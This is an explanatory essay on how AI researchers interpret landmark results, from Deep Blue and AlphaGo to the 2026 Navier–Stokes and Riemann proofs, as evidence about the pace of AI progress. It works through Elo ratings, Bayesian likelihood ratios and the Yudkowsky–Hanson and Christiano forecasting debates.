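# How AI researchers interpret landmark results as evidence about the pace of progress

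## Landmark results and how they can count as evidence

A landmark result in artificial intelligence (AI) is a widely noticed first, such as a program beating a champion or solving a famous open problem. Researchers often cite landmark results as evidence about the pace of progress, meaning how fast AI capability rises per year on some stated measure, but they often disagree about what a result shows. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. These games set off one of the longest of these disagreements, with well-informed people drawing opposite conclusions from them.

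The AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, took the games as a small preview of sudden gains. One company with a big insight had jumped far ahead of everyone else, he argued, and it had needed only five months to get from an exciting result to a much bigger one. He had already told readers in January, after the news of the win over Fan Hui, that here was a sign that little time might remain before far more capable AI. Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997, he added, had been no such sign. (The forum user user-inactivated quoted the remark at the time.)

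The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier debated Yudkowsky over whether a single team could get far ahead of the rest of the world in AI, disagreed. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that small teams do sometimes make a big leap in one narrow product, and that the Go program was "not obviously a significant outlier" among software. Just before the Lee match, Brundage (2016) examined the Fan Hui games in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*. He thought it unclear whether AlphaGo had departed from the earlier trend after accounting for the unusual amount of hardware, data and expert effort behind it. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* accepted that the result was a milestone but called it relatively narrow, arguing that machines will probably outdo people at any task with a precise enough goal.

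Later results have met with much the same range of readings. These are the ones that come up most:

| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM) | Beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov |
| 2016 | AlphaGo (Google DeepMind) | Beat Lee Sedol at Go, 4–1 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero (Google DeepMind) | Surpassed AlphaGo without learning from any human games |
| July 2025 | Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score |
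| September 2026 | Internal OpenAI model | Proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down |
| November 2026 | Claude (Anthropic), working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers |

The two results of 2026, on the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann Hypothesis, answer questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Alpöge said he found the Riemann proof "working with Claude", as Yates reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026). That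 proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day after its release.

### Search, learning and human-level AI

Search means computing ahead through possible moves or steps before choosing one. Deep Blue relied on it heavily. Nielsen explains in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that the program looked through enormous numbers of positions and scored each with a function of more than 8,000 factors. The factors mostly expressed what chess players already knew, for instance that a rook is worth about five pawns, and a little less when a pawn of its own colour blocks it.

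AlphaGo combined learning with search. Learning means adjusting a system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, using data or the system's own play, before anyone uses it. AlphaGo's policy network proposed likely good moves, and its value network estimated who was winning. Both were neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a great many adjustable parameters. The policy network learned first from 150,000 games between good human players and then from self-play, meaning games the system played against itself.

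Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as people can. Definitions vary in detail. Hanson's, on Overcoming Bias, requires near-human competence across almost the entire range of mental tasks that matter to an economy. A Go program covers far less than that range, so anyone who cites one as evidence about human-level AI needs a further argument connecting Go to the other tasks.

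### The Elo scale

Games have one advantage over most other tasks as a place to measure progress, which is that playing strength has a scale. The Elo rating gives each player a number, and the gap between two players' numbers gives the expected score between them, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If the stronger player leads by D points, the expected score P per game is close to

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

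This approximation appears in *Some comments on the Rating system*, from the international chess federation (FIDE). For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so P = 1/1.316, or about 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, and no lead gives 50%. P depends only on the difference between the two ratings. The rules of FIDE (2023) describe the scale itself as arbitrary, so a rating of 3000 means nothing unless one knows who else is on the list.

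An expected score of 76% is also not quite the same as winning 76% of the time, because a draw counts as half a point. In chess, a player who won 52 games out of a hundred and drew the other 48 would score 76%. Scientific American overlooks this when it says that a program rated 3100 would beat a person rated 2900 in roughly 76% of games. In Go, the usual scoring rules make draws very rare, so Brundage can fairly describe a 200-point lead as winning about three quarters of the time.

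A short match gives only a rough estimate of a rating gap. Applying the rating formula in reverse to AlphaGo's 4–1 score against Lee gives a lead of about 240 points. But if two players are equally strong, each has a 6 in 32 chance, nearly one in five, of winning at least four games out of five. The 5–0 score against Fan Hui is an even worse measurement, because no finite gap corresponds to a perfect score. FIDE calls the difference indeterminate in such cases and enters a notional 800. The famous matches alone are therefore only weak evidence of how many points a program gained in a year. Measuring that requires many more games against opponents of known strength.

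### When a result is evidence

Suppose there are two views about the pace of progress. People who hold view A think it is fast, and they gave some event a 40% chance of happening by a certain date. People who hold view B think it is slow, and they gave the same event a 10% chance. An onlooker at first thinks A and B are equally likely, and then the event happens by that date.

Picture 200 worlds, 100 in which A is true and 100 in which B is true. The event happens in 40 of the A worlds and 10 of the B worlds. That makes 50 worlds with the event, and in 40 of them A is true, so the onlooker should now give A a probability of 80%. As a formula:

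P(A given the event) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80

An update is a change like this one in how probable someone thinks a claim is, made in response to evidence. Using odds gives the same answer more quickly. The event was four times as probable if A is true as if B is true, so the odds on A go from 1:1 to 4:1.

The ratio of 40% to 10% determines how far the onlooker moves from 50%. If both views had given the event a 40% chance, the ratio would be 1 and the onlooker would stay at 50%. The event would then give no reason to prefer one view to the other, however astonishing it was.

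It is also evidence when the event doesn't happen. The chance of no result by the date was 60% on view A and 90% on view B, so an observer who sees the date pass without one should lower the probability of A from 50% to 40%. This change is smaller than the rise to 80% after a result, but it happens more often, and over many such cases the two balance out. Someone who updates on every landmark result but never on the years without one will drift towards believing in fast progress, whether or not progress is fast.

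People can also reason correctly from the same event and still disagree. An onlooker who started at 10% on view A should move to about 31% after the event, and would still think that progress is probably slow. One who started at 90% should move to about 97%. Both have multiplied their odds on view A by four.

Some of the disagreement over AlphaGo has this form, but much of it is about the likelihood ratio. Yudkowsky thought the result matched his model of AI progress and not Hanson's, because a single company had leapt past its competitors with a mostly new design and without buying or borrowing their accumulated tricks. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in effect, that his own view had also made the event reasonably probable. He wrote that innovation within one firm's product is often lumpy, and that a Go program has about the scope of an ordinary product. He doubted that anything as broad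 as human-level AI would come about in the same way. If he is right about ordinary software, the ratio is close to 1, and the games should have changed hardly anyone's mind about how human-level AI will come about. He said he could be persuaded by a formal dataset of software projects in which some group of AI programs stood out for the scope, generality and lumpiness of its gains.

### Why the forecast has to come first

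The calculation works only if the 40% and the 10% were set before the event, because afterwards people can make almost any view fit the result. Someone who expected slow progress can say that Go was always a special case, and someone who expected fast progress can forget the years when little happened.

Few numerical forecasts existed for AlphaGo. People at DeepMind and elsewhere said that experts had thought the win was a decade or more away, and the press repeated it, but Brundage knew of no rigorous effort to find out what experts had expected. Some were indeed pessimistic, including Rémi Coulom, who designed one of the leading Go programs, but others had publicly disagreed with him before the announcement. Surprise that people report after the fact has a similar weakness. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that when the company set its model on the six open Millennium problems, "we didn't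 expect it to solve any" (The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). This is good evidence that expectations were low, but it doesn't show whether they were 20% or 1%, a twentyfold difference.

Brundage did better than most by writing down in advance what each outcome of the Lee match would mean to him. A win should raise confidence that AlphaGo's kind of learning keeps improving with more hardware and data, while a loss might suggest that some aspects of cognition benefit less from them. He forecast that AlphaGo had "a very good chance", but without a number we can't tell how much the result should have changed his views.

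Yudkowsky also made a forecast, while the first game still seemed in doubt. He wrote that a narrow result, with either player winning three games instead of four or five, would surprise him most. He reasoned that the range of human skill is narrow compared with the range open to machines, so a program will usually be far below the best players or far above them. The 4–1 score matched his forecast, but two exactly equal players would also produce a 4–1 or 5–0 score, one way or the other, 37.5% of the time (in 12 of the 32 equally likely sequences of wins and losses). Even if Yudkowsky had been certain of a lopsided score, then, the result would have favoured his view over an even contest by a factor of less than three. Few of the people who disagreed with him about AI were committed to an even contest anyway.

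Yudkowsky's longer commentary is a good example of the opposite procedure. He wrote it after AlphaGo had won two games and posted it while the program was winning the third. In much of it, he explains why positions that looked balanced to professionals were signs of play beyond human understanding. AlphaGo then made some strange moves and lost the fourth game. To his credit, Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the post.

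Researchers can still score old predictions that came without probabilities, though doing so takes some judgment. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reviews the incidental predictions that the two men made in their debate and concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. It adds that one could argue for anything from a rough tie to a clear win for Hanson, depending on how the topics are weighted.

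A forecast can be about past events, as long as the forecaster commits to it before looking at the answer. In a long exchange on AI forecasting with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky was overrating the size of AlphaGo's jump. He asked what Yudkowsky expected a graph of chess programs' strength over time to look like, and whether it would show a noticeable jump when neural networks for judging positions arrived. The data already existed, but their views could still have led them to different predictions about it.

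### Was it impressive, was it early, does it generalise?

Howlett (2026), in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, reported that a mathematician compared the Navier–Stokes proof to Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov. The comparison is high praise for how impressive the proof was. Applied to the proof's wider consequences, it would suggest that they will be small, since Deep Blue's technology, as Nielsen says, turned out to be useful for chess and not much else. Arguments about landmark results often confuse different meanings of "significant", which can mean at least three things.

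Calling a result a landmark can mean that the performance was impressive, usually in comparison with people. Luong and Lockhart (2025), for example, report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that only about 8% of contestants at the Mathematical Olympiad win gold. A performance can be impressive even if the methods are not new. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* found no genuinely novel insights in AlphaGo's algorithms and credited the result to a superb combination of familiar ones. But impressiveness is not part of the calculation with views A and B, so it matters only if it bears on how probable the result was.

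Calling a result a landmark can mean that it was early. This meaning bears most directly on the pace of progress, but whether a result was early depends on what it is compared with. A result can come before the date forecasters predicted and still fit the trend in past measurements, if the forecasters ignored that trend. It can also arrive when people expected it because they had heard that a large company was about to spend heavily on the problem.

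A landmark result can also be evidence that success will generalise to other problems. Nielsen thought the core question about AlphaGo was whether its underlying advances would have broader implications. He did not think this was settled by Go being harder than chess, or by the win coming ten years earlier than expected. He expected broader implications because neural networks had learned to recognise patterns in video games, images and sound as well as in Go. The AlphaGo paper ended with the hope of human-level performance in other seemingly intractable domains, a line Gleiser quotes in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*. But Nielsen also warned that "intuition" is a loose name for many mental activities, and that networks that capture some of them may be no good at others.

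Brundage argued of AlphaGo that progress on general methods for building narrow systems need not bring much progress on general systems. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) argues similarly that the methods behind AlphaGo's successor would probably apply well beyond Go, but that the program itself was narrow and dealt with a problem that is hard for people and relatively simple for computers.

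The Olympiad scores of 2025 show that the three answers can differ widely. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reports that mathematicians were shocked and that few had expected programs to get that good that quickly. So the result was impressive and, by most people's informal expectations, early. But it did not show that AI would do well at research, since Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof tested this by giving entrants a week to have their models solve ten research-level questions, which mathematicians had picked because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. The models solved more than half.

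## The view that a landmark is one point on a trend

AlphaGo was much stronger than any earlier Go program, but it also ran on much more hardware, and far more people had worked on it. Some researchers think that differences like these explain most landmark results. In their view, capability rises fairly steadily with the resources people put into it. A landmark result comes when somebody suddenly puts in a lot more, or when steady progress draws sudden attention by passing a level the public is watching, such as the strength of a world champion.

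### Hardware, data and effort

Brundage applied this reasoning to AlphaGo in 2016. He argued that one should ask how much of its strength came from hardware, then data, then effort, before attributing any of it to the new algorithms.

The differences in hardware were enormous. A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor, and a GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks. These are the machines the programs played on, as far as Brundage could establish:

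| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (Rémi Coulom) | Slightly fewer than 48 | 0 |
| Darkfmcts3 (Facebook), largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, standard single-machine version | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 |

DeepMind rated AlphaGo on many hardware configurations, at two seconds per move. The Elo ratings ranged from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional. A player with an 800-point lead should win about 99% of games. The algorithms were the same throughout, so the difference in ratings came from hardware alone.

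DeepMind's main comparison with other programs showed AlphaGo far ahead, but it used the version with eight GPUs and a larger one spread over many machines. With one GPU, AlphaGo would have ranked only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, which had been among the best programs, and it might not have ranked above the newest version of Zen. That version had briefly reached a high amateur rank (7 dan) on an online Go server in January 2016, reportedly thanks to neural networks, and Facebook's program had gained two or three ranks in a few months. Other developers were already improving Go programs with neural networks, and DeepMind's chart left out their latest results.

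Subtracting all 800 points from AlphaGo's achievement would be a mistake, though, because they measure how much hardware helped AlphaGo's design, and an older program might have gained much less from 280 GPUs. Crazy Stone didn't use GPUs at all. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's, which is the right experiment, but he had no such result to report. His figures also cover only test-time computation, which is used to choose moves, and leave out training. The one-GPU version played with networks that DeepMind had already trained at great expense, so a small project could not really have built even that version.

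Training data is harder to adjust for. Brundage did not know what data comparable programs had used. He thought the human games AlphaGo trained on might explain part of its strength, and that nobody would know how much until DeepMind tried training on self-play alone. AlphaGo Zero later succeeded without human games, so they were not essential, though they may well have helped DeepMind beat a professional as early as 2015.

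Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo. The lower number comes from a remark by David Silver, one of the team's leaders, and the higher one from the author list of the AlphaGo paper. Facebook had one or two people on its Go program. Silver and his colleague Aja Huang also knew a great deal about computer Go, and their knowledge shaped the choice of networks, the order of the training and some hand-made features in the search. If DeepMind had instead beaten Fan Hui with an unchanged version of DQN, its existing system for learning Atari video games, the win would have meant a good deal more. Brundage thought the size of the team made the win slightly less significant, because one should expect progress when a large team of experts works on a problem.

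He did not claim that these adjustments explained everything. He guessed that AlphaGo was somewhat better than earlier programs on equal hardware, and he thought policy and value networks might be important elsewhere. But he argued that the win over Fan Hui could not establish either by itself.

### Several states of the art

Brundage (2015), in *Modeling progress in AI*, complained that theories about the pace of AI progress were rarely specific enough to test or extrapolate. He wanted models that account for faster hardware, better algorithms and human effort together. He also proposed tracking several states of the art instead of one, distinguished by the resources used to achieve them.

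A chart of Go strength over time could have a separate line for each level of resources. One line would show the best that one or two programmers can do with a few dozen processors, and another the best that a dozen or more leading researchers can do with two thousand processors. Crazy Stone belongs on the first line and the largest AlphaGo on the second. A single line through both would make the improvement in Go programs look abrupt, but part of the change would come from switching from a small project to a large one.

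This is a sensible way to keep records, but it doesn't show whether AlphaGo was early. No earlier Go project had been nearly as large, so the second line had no earlier points, and nobody could say whether AlphaGo was above or below the trend for projects of its size.

The date of a project also affects how big its jump looks, because the same algorithms can do more on later hardware. Brundage imagined DeepMind using the same algorithms ten or twenty years later, when the program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one leap. Ten or twenty years earlier, they would probably not have reached superhuman play at all. With plentiful hardware, a program can jump past the narrow range of human skill that Yudkowsky's forecast for the Lee match relied on.

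Brundage also used DeepMind's hardware figures to estimate how strong AlphaGo would be in the Lee match. He plotted its Elo rating against its number of GPUs, then extended the trend from two seconds per move to the rough equivalent of five minutes, which is 150 times as long and closer to match conditions. Assuming extra hardware kept giving the same returns, he projected a rating of roughly 3,500, about Lee's level. He admitted that the returns might diminish, but a naive model is often better than none. AlphaGo's 4–1 win fits the projection but doesn't test it very well. DeepMind had also been improving the algorithms since October, so we can't tell from the match how much of the gain came from them and how much from more computing.

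### Where jumps are likely

Brundage's adjustments explain a particular result after it has happened. In conversations with Yudkowsky in 2021, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gave a more general account of where large jumps should occur.

Christiano would be surprised by a giant jump on a problem where many people are already making slow, steady progress. He also thinks many people will usually be working on a problem if solving it is worth a lot of money. Together, these claims imply that large jumps are most likely where few people have worked and little money is at stake, and become rarer as more people compete. He stressed that this describes what is typical and does not rule out any jump.

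The reasoning is partly statistical, since progress averaged over many projects is steadier than progress in any one of them. In a crowded field, people find the easy improvements quickly, and each new one is a small part of the total. A single project can still improve suddenly by adopting a technique it had lacked, but the leading projects will have adopted it already.

New approaches also tend to start out worse than the old ones and then improve faster. When money is at stake, people notice a promising approach and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, so an observer can track the performance of both and estimate when that will happen. In a small field, often nobody pays attention until the new approach is already ahead, so its success seems sudden.

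Christiano expects smooth progress only in things that many people are trying hard to improve. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the conversations, illustrated this with early aircraft. The cost of travelling a mile should change smoothly because a whole industry was working on it, but the height a machine could fly might jump suddenly because almost nobody was trying to increase it.

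Christiano said that within a few years of 2021, he would be very surprised if a clever idea helped as much as quadrupling spending on computation. The transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, had far exceeded that in 2017. By the figures he looked up, it was worth a factor of about 100 in translating English into German and about 10 in translating English into French. He expected gains of that size to stop as the field became more crowded.

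### Why AlphaGo did not surprise Christiano

Yudkowsky said several times that AlphaGo should have surprised people who think like Christiano. Christiano disagreed, mainly because so few people had been trying to build strong Go programs. Individual programmers had been setting the state of the art until a large laboratory arrived, and his account predicts a jump in that situation. He also thought that DeepMind had added neural networks to existing Go methods in almost the most straightforward way.

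Christiano also argued that the jump was smaller than Yudkowsky thought. Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of handicap stones the weaker player receives, and Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about one stone a year. The best programs of 2012 had reached 4 or 5 dan on the amateur scale. About four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, with one of those stones coming from extra computation during play. By this estimate, AlphaGo was close to the old trend when it first beat a professional.

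AlphaGo Zero was another matter. Christiano at first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule. He then redid the sum in Elo points. DeepMind's figures put AlphaGo Zero about 3,200 points above the 2012 program, and he took the earlier rate of progress to be about 200 points a year:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

Only five years had passed, so the program was 11 years ahead. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware used in play, and a bit more because self-play exaggerates rating differences among the strongest programs, which left seven to nine years. In a later addition to the conversation, he settled on about ten and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

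Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen stones as the measure after the event because they made the result look predictable. From his own sense of Go, he thought that going from a good amateur to the top professional rank in four years was a huge leap. Christiano replied that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was using stones only as a name for a fixed difference in Elo.

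A ten-year gap is a discontinuity by any ordinary standard, a result well above what the earlier trend predicted for its date. After Christiano conceded the gap, his claim that the games shouldn't have surprised him depended almost entirely on how little anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind. This is still a decent argument, but it means that AlphaGo and its successor fit a trend only if the trend relates strength to resources rather than to time.

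### Can the view absorb any result?

Yudkowsky objected that people can reconcile this view with anything. He argued that however abrupt a future breakthrough is, somebody will find earlier systems in hindsight that seem to lead up to it and call the progress smooth. In his opinion, AlphaGo contained very little new technology, yet it broke the trend in Go strength. If so, a technology can develop gradually while its capabilities change suddenly.

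Christiano's account makes a jump unlikely in a crowded field but unsurprising in a nearly empty one, so its prediction depends on how the field is defined. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were spending billions on better software, but few people were working on Go programs. Christiano answered that investment in software as a whole doesn't show how hard it is to improve at Go. This seems right, but it is much easier to say after the event. The proofs of 2026 raise the same difficulty, since mathematicians had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for generations, but hardly anyone had been able to set thousands of capable AI agents to work on it.

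Yudkowsky and Christiano applied the argument to EfficientZero, a program from 2021 that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames of video. By one estimate, DeepMind's MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to do as well. Yudkowsky thought that this, if true, refuted Christiano's view outright, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same line of research. Christiano pointed out that MuZero had not held the record on this test. Few people were competing on it, and he guessed that the leading programs had already been improving by a factor of two to four each year.

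Christiano also described what would have counted against his view. If DeepMind had tried about as hard as EfficientZero's creators to do well on this test, and had failed, he would have given a new project of the same size only a 10–20% chance of making big progress. He added that one can't refute a view by collecting events that were 10% likely under it, unless they were more likely under a rival view that did at least as well at predicting the occasions when nothing dramatic happened.

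In the comments on *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), Christiano also responded by offering to bet with Yudkowsky on any topic in AI, science or technology, and to let Yudkowsky choose the question. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo and transformers as embarrassments for the other side without committing to predictions. Yudkowsky replied that their stories differed mostly about the end, and that for the near future both of them would extrapolate straight lines for as long as there were lines to extrapolate. Christiano said that in that case Yudkowsky should not announce in five years that the world had turned out as he said.

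Christiano has the better of this exchange, because either side can easily claim afterward to have been right. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works, Yudkowsky says that he had not foreseen AlphaGo either and that he lost money betting against the speed of its gains. He concluded that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he was. He may be right, but there are no earlier numerical forecasts from him and Christiano to compare.

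### What the view predicts

If Christiano is right, landmark results many years ahead of trend should be common in neglected fields and rare in fields with thousands of researchers and billions of dollars. Someone who thinks a simple new method can bring sudden gains in almost any field has no reason to expect this pattern. Brundage's analysis suggests another test, comparing systems with equal resources. Most of a jump should disappear in that comparison unless it came mainly from a new idea.

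The view also differs from the opinion that success at a game is little evidence about anything else. Christiano expected AI to become gradually more valuable in many industries at once, as investment rose. In the comments on *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"*, he guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its annual growth would be closer to a factor of two than a factor of ten. He would not be especially surprised if an industry that spent $1 billion a year on development went from no profit to $1 billion a year, but he thought the idea of someone spending $1 billion and then earning $100 billion a year was crazy.

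In the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it came before AI had greatly sped up the world economy, would fit his picture of the future better than Christiano's. Christiano put the chance of an automated proof coming before sustained world growth of 7% a year at one in three. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to end the world, put the chance of a proof before then at about 65% if the end was relatively far off, and 40% if it was only about five years away. The proof came in November 2026, when the world economy was growing far more slowly than 7% a year. If a proof by a mathematician working with Claude counts as automated, the result favours Yudkowsky, but by a factor of about two at most. Christiano had also said, a few days after giving his estimate, that such a proof would not surprise him much, because he couldn't tell where formal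 mathematics belonged among the useful things that AI might learn to do.

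## The view that landmarks show simple methods bringing sudden gains

Yudkowsky thinks a simple new method can bring huge gains in a short time, even where people have been accumulating skill for centuries. He argued this in October 2017 in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay continued his nine-year argument with Robin Hanson.

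### The debate with Hanson

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that began on a blog in late 2008 and continued at a live debate in 2011. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours and to leave one system far smarter than any other. Hanson expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he thought the growth would be spread over many firms and no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

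Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which improves its tools, uses the better tools to make further improvements, and keeps nearly all the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood what such tools could do long before others. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the tools had not made his team radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, and that most tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

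Yudkowsky put much more weight on the key insights. In 2011 he guessed that about ten of them separated existing AI from superhuman AI, and perhaps only one or two important ones. He thought architecture, the basic design of a mind or program, mattered most. He argued that people outcompete chimpanzees because they have better-designed brains. Hanson saw the better brain as a one-time gain that let people start accumulating culture, and he attributed the rest of their advantage to that culture. He said we would still outcompete people with slightly better brains if they were left in a forest without our culture.

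### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned only from self-play, starting with random moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had one neural network where AlphaGo had two, and its only input was the stones on the board, while earlier versions also used hand-made features. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, whereas the version that beat Lee had used 48.

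Go players have worked out standard sequences and tactics over centuries, and experts teach them to children. DeepMind discarded all of this when it built AlphaGo Zero, and got a stronger program. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be arguing that accumulated knowledge of this kind would prevent AI from advancing rapidly in many fields at once. Yudkowsky had said during the debate that "human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap", and he took AlphaGo Zero as confirmation.

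The 100–0 score exaggerates how much DeepMind gained by discarding human games, though. Silver and Hassabis rate the version that beat Lee at about 3,700 Elo points, AlphaGo Master, a later version that also started from human games, at about 4,800, and AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training, at a little over 5,000. So most of the improvement since the Lee match had already happened in a program that learned from human games. AlphaGo Zero did show that those games were unnecessary, which is the point Yudkowsky's argument most depends on.

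As with the original AlphaGo, Yudkowsky thought a single laboratory should not have pulled so far ahead if Hanson were right. On Hanson's view, adapting AI to a new task should have required many components, which specialised companies would develop and sell to everyone, but AlphaGo Zero needed very few. Yudkowsky suggested that other groups could not build their own because Google had chips that nobody else could get, or because DeepMind was unusually good at using existing ideas, or both. Neither explanation weakens Hanson's position very much, because only a large company with many suppliers can make such chips, and the ideas came from a research community that shares its results.

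The speed impressed Yudkowsky as well. Within about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind largely lost interest in the contest. Most of his case for foom had been about self-improvement, meaning an AI that redesigns itself. AlphaGo Zero improved by playing itself, but people designed its network and training procedure, and the program changed neither. Yudkowsky concluded that gains resembling foom don't require self-improvement, because DeepMind's researchers had achieved them just by improving and simplifying the design.

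He admitted losing money on bets against the speed of AlphaGo's gains, but those losses don't refute his view. If his view gave the gains a 10% chance and Hanson's gave them 2%, he would have been right to bet against them, and the gains would still have multiplied the odds of his view over Hanson's by five. But the result surprised both men, and it is even stronger evidence for the views of anyone who expected it, for instance because they knew how much DeepMind was about to invest in Go.

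Yudkowsky foresaw the objection that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He answered that people had the same closed system and took centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. He argued that anyone who still expected slow progress would now have to assume that the wider world is full of facts that are very hard to learn, even for a system that learns this fast. They would also have to assume that people had gathered those facts over centuries and that AI could not absorb them quickly from people. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", because he thought the world would end if it was false. He wanted its defenders to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

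### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied within days that Yudkowsky was answering the wrong question. He repeated a point he had made about AlphaGo, that rapid progress on a narrow task was not unusual. In his view, the dispute was about how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with those of the rest of the world, across a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. He thought average progress across those tasks had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

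Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to older tools such as sorting and linear regression. A sorting program can put a million names in order faster than any person. Linear regression finds the straight-line relationship that best fits a set of data, and it can be built from a more basic tool, matrix inversion. These tools are simple, work in many fields, and far exceed what people can do unaided, but even together they had not brought anyone close to human-level AI. Hanson praised AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected more, but he doubted that it was the last tool anyone would need, or even close to the last.

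Hanson agreed that architecture matters a lot within one simple tool. But he argued that programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, and that their main difficulty is usually keeping the complexity under control. This was what he had meant by saying that architecture was not the key to human-level AI. He accepted that Yudkowsky might be right if a few simple tools, combined in fairly obvious ways and given enough data, could eventually do almost every job in the economy. The team that found the last tool might then leap past everyone else. Hanson thought this view was wrong, though he admitted that neither view was easy to disprove.

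He therefore thought that finding one more simple tool was hardly evidence either way, since he had never said that people had found them all. He wanted evidence about how complex broadly capable systems are. The human brain is arguably one such system, and he suggested also looking at the strongest and broadest existing software.

Some readers objected that AlphaGo Zero must be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Hanson replied by comparing landmark results to terrorist attacks. A large attack is weak evidence that attacks have become more common, but days without one are evidence that they haven't. Years without a landmark result likewise count against Yudkowsky's view, so the changes in belief may cancel out over the whole record.

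But the comparison with sorting understates what AlphaGo Zero achieved. Earlier game programs relied on a lot of built-in knowledge about their games, such as Deep Blue's thousands of factors. AlphaGo Zero replaced most of that with a single learning method and played better. Hanson doubted that simple tools would make complicated combinations unnecessary on a large scale. AlphaGo Zero did this in one board game, which is not much evidence about the whole economy.

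### How much should the result change anyone's mind?

Neither man had given a probability for a program like AlphaGo Zero, so any likelihood ratio is partly guesswork. Suppose someone had thought the two views equally likely, and Yudkowsky's view gave a 20% chance that by 2017 a program would master a game as hard as Go without human examples. If Hanson's view gave the same result a 10% chance, that person should now give Yudkowsky's view 67%. If Hanson's view also gave it 20%, they should stay at 50%. They should go as high as 91% only if Hanson's view gave it about 2%.

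Hanson's earlier writing seems to offer little support for the 2% figure. His claims about accumulated knowledge concerned species, economies and AI with broad abilities. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed out that games were an exception to the need for human knowledge, and that researchers mostly knew this by 2008. A ratio of about two seems generous enough to Yudkowsky on this point.

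The result is somewhat less favorable to Hanson's view of design. He wrote in 2011 that AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that new architecture deserved only a little of the credit for recent ones. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days, while its predecessor played 30 million over several months, according to Smithsonian's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. David Silver said this showed that "algorithms matter much more" than big data and massive computation.

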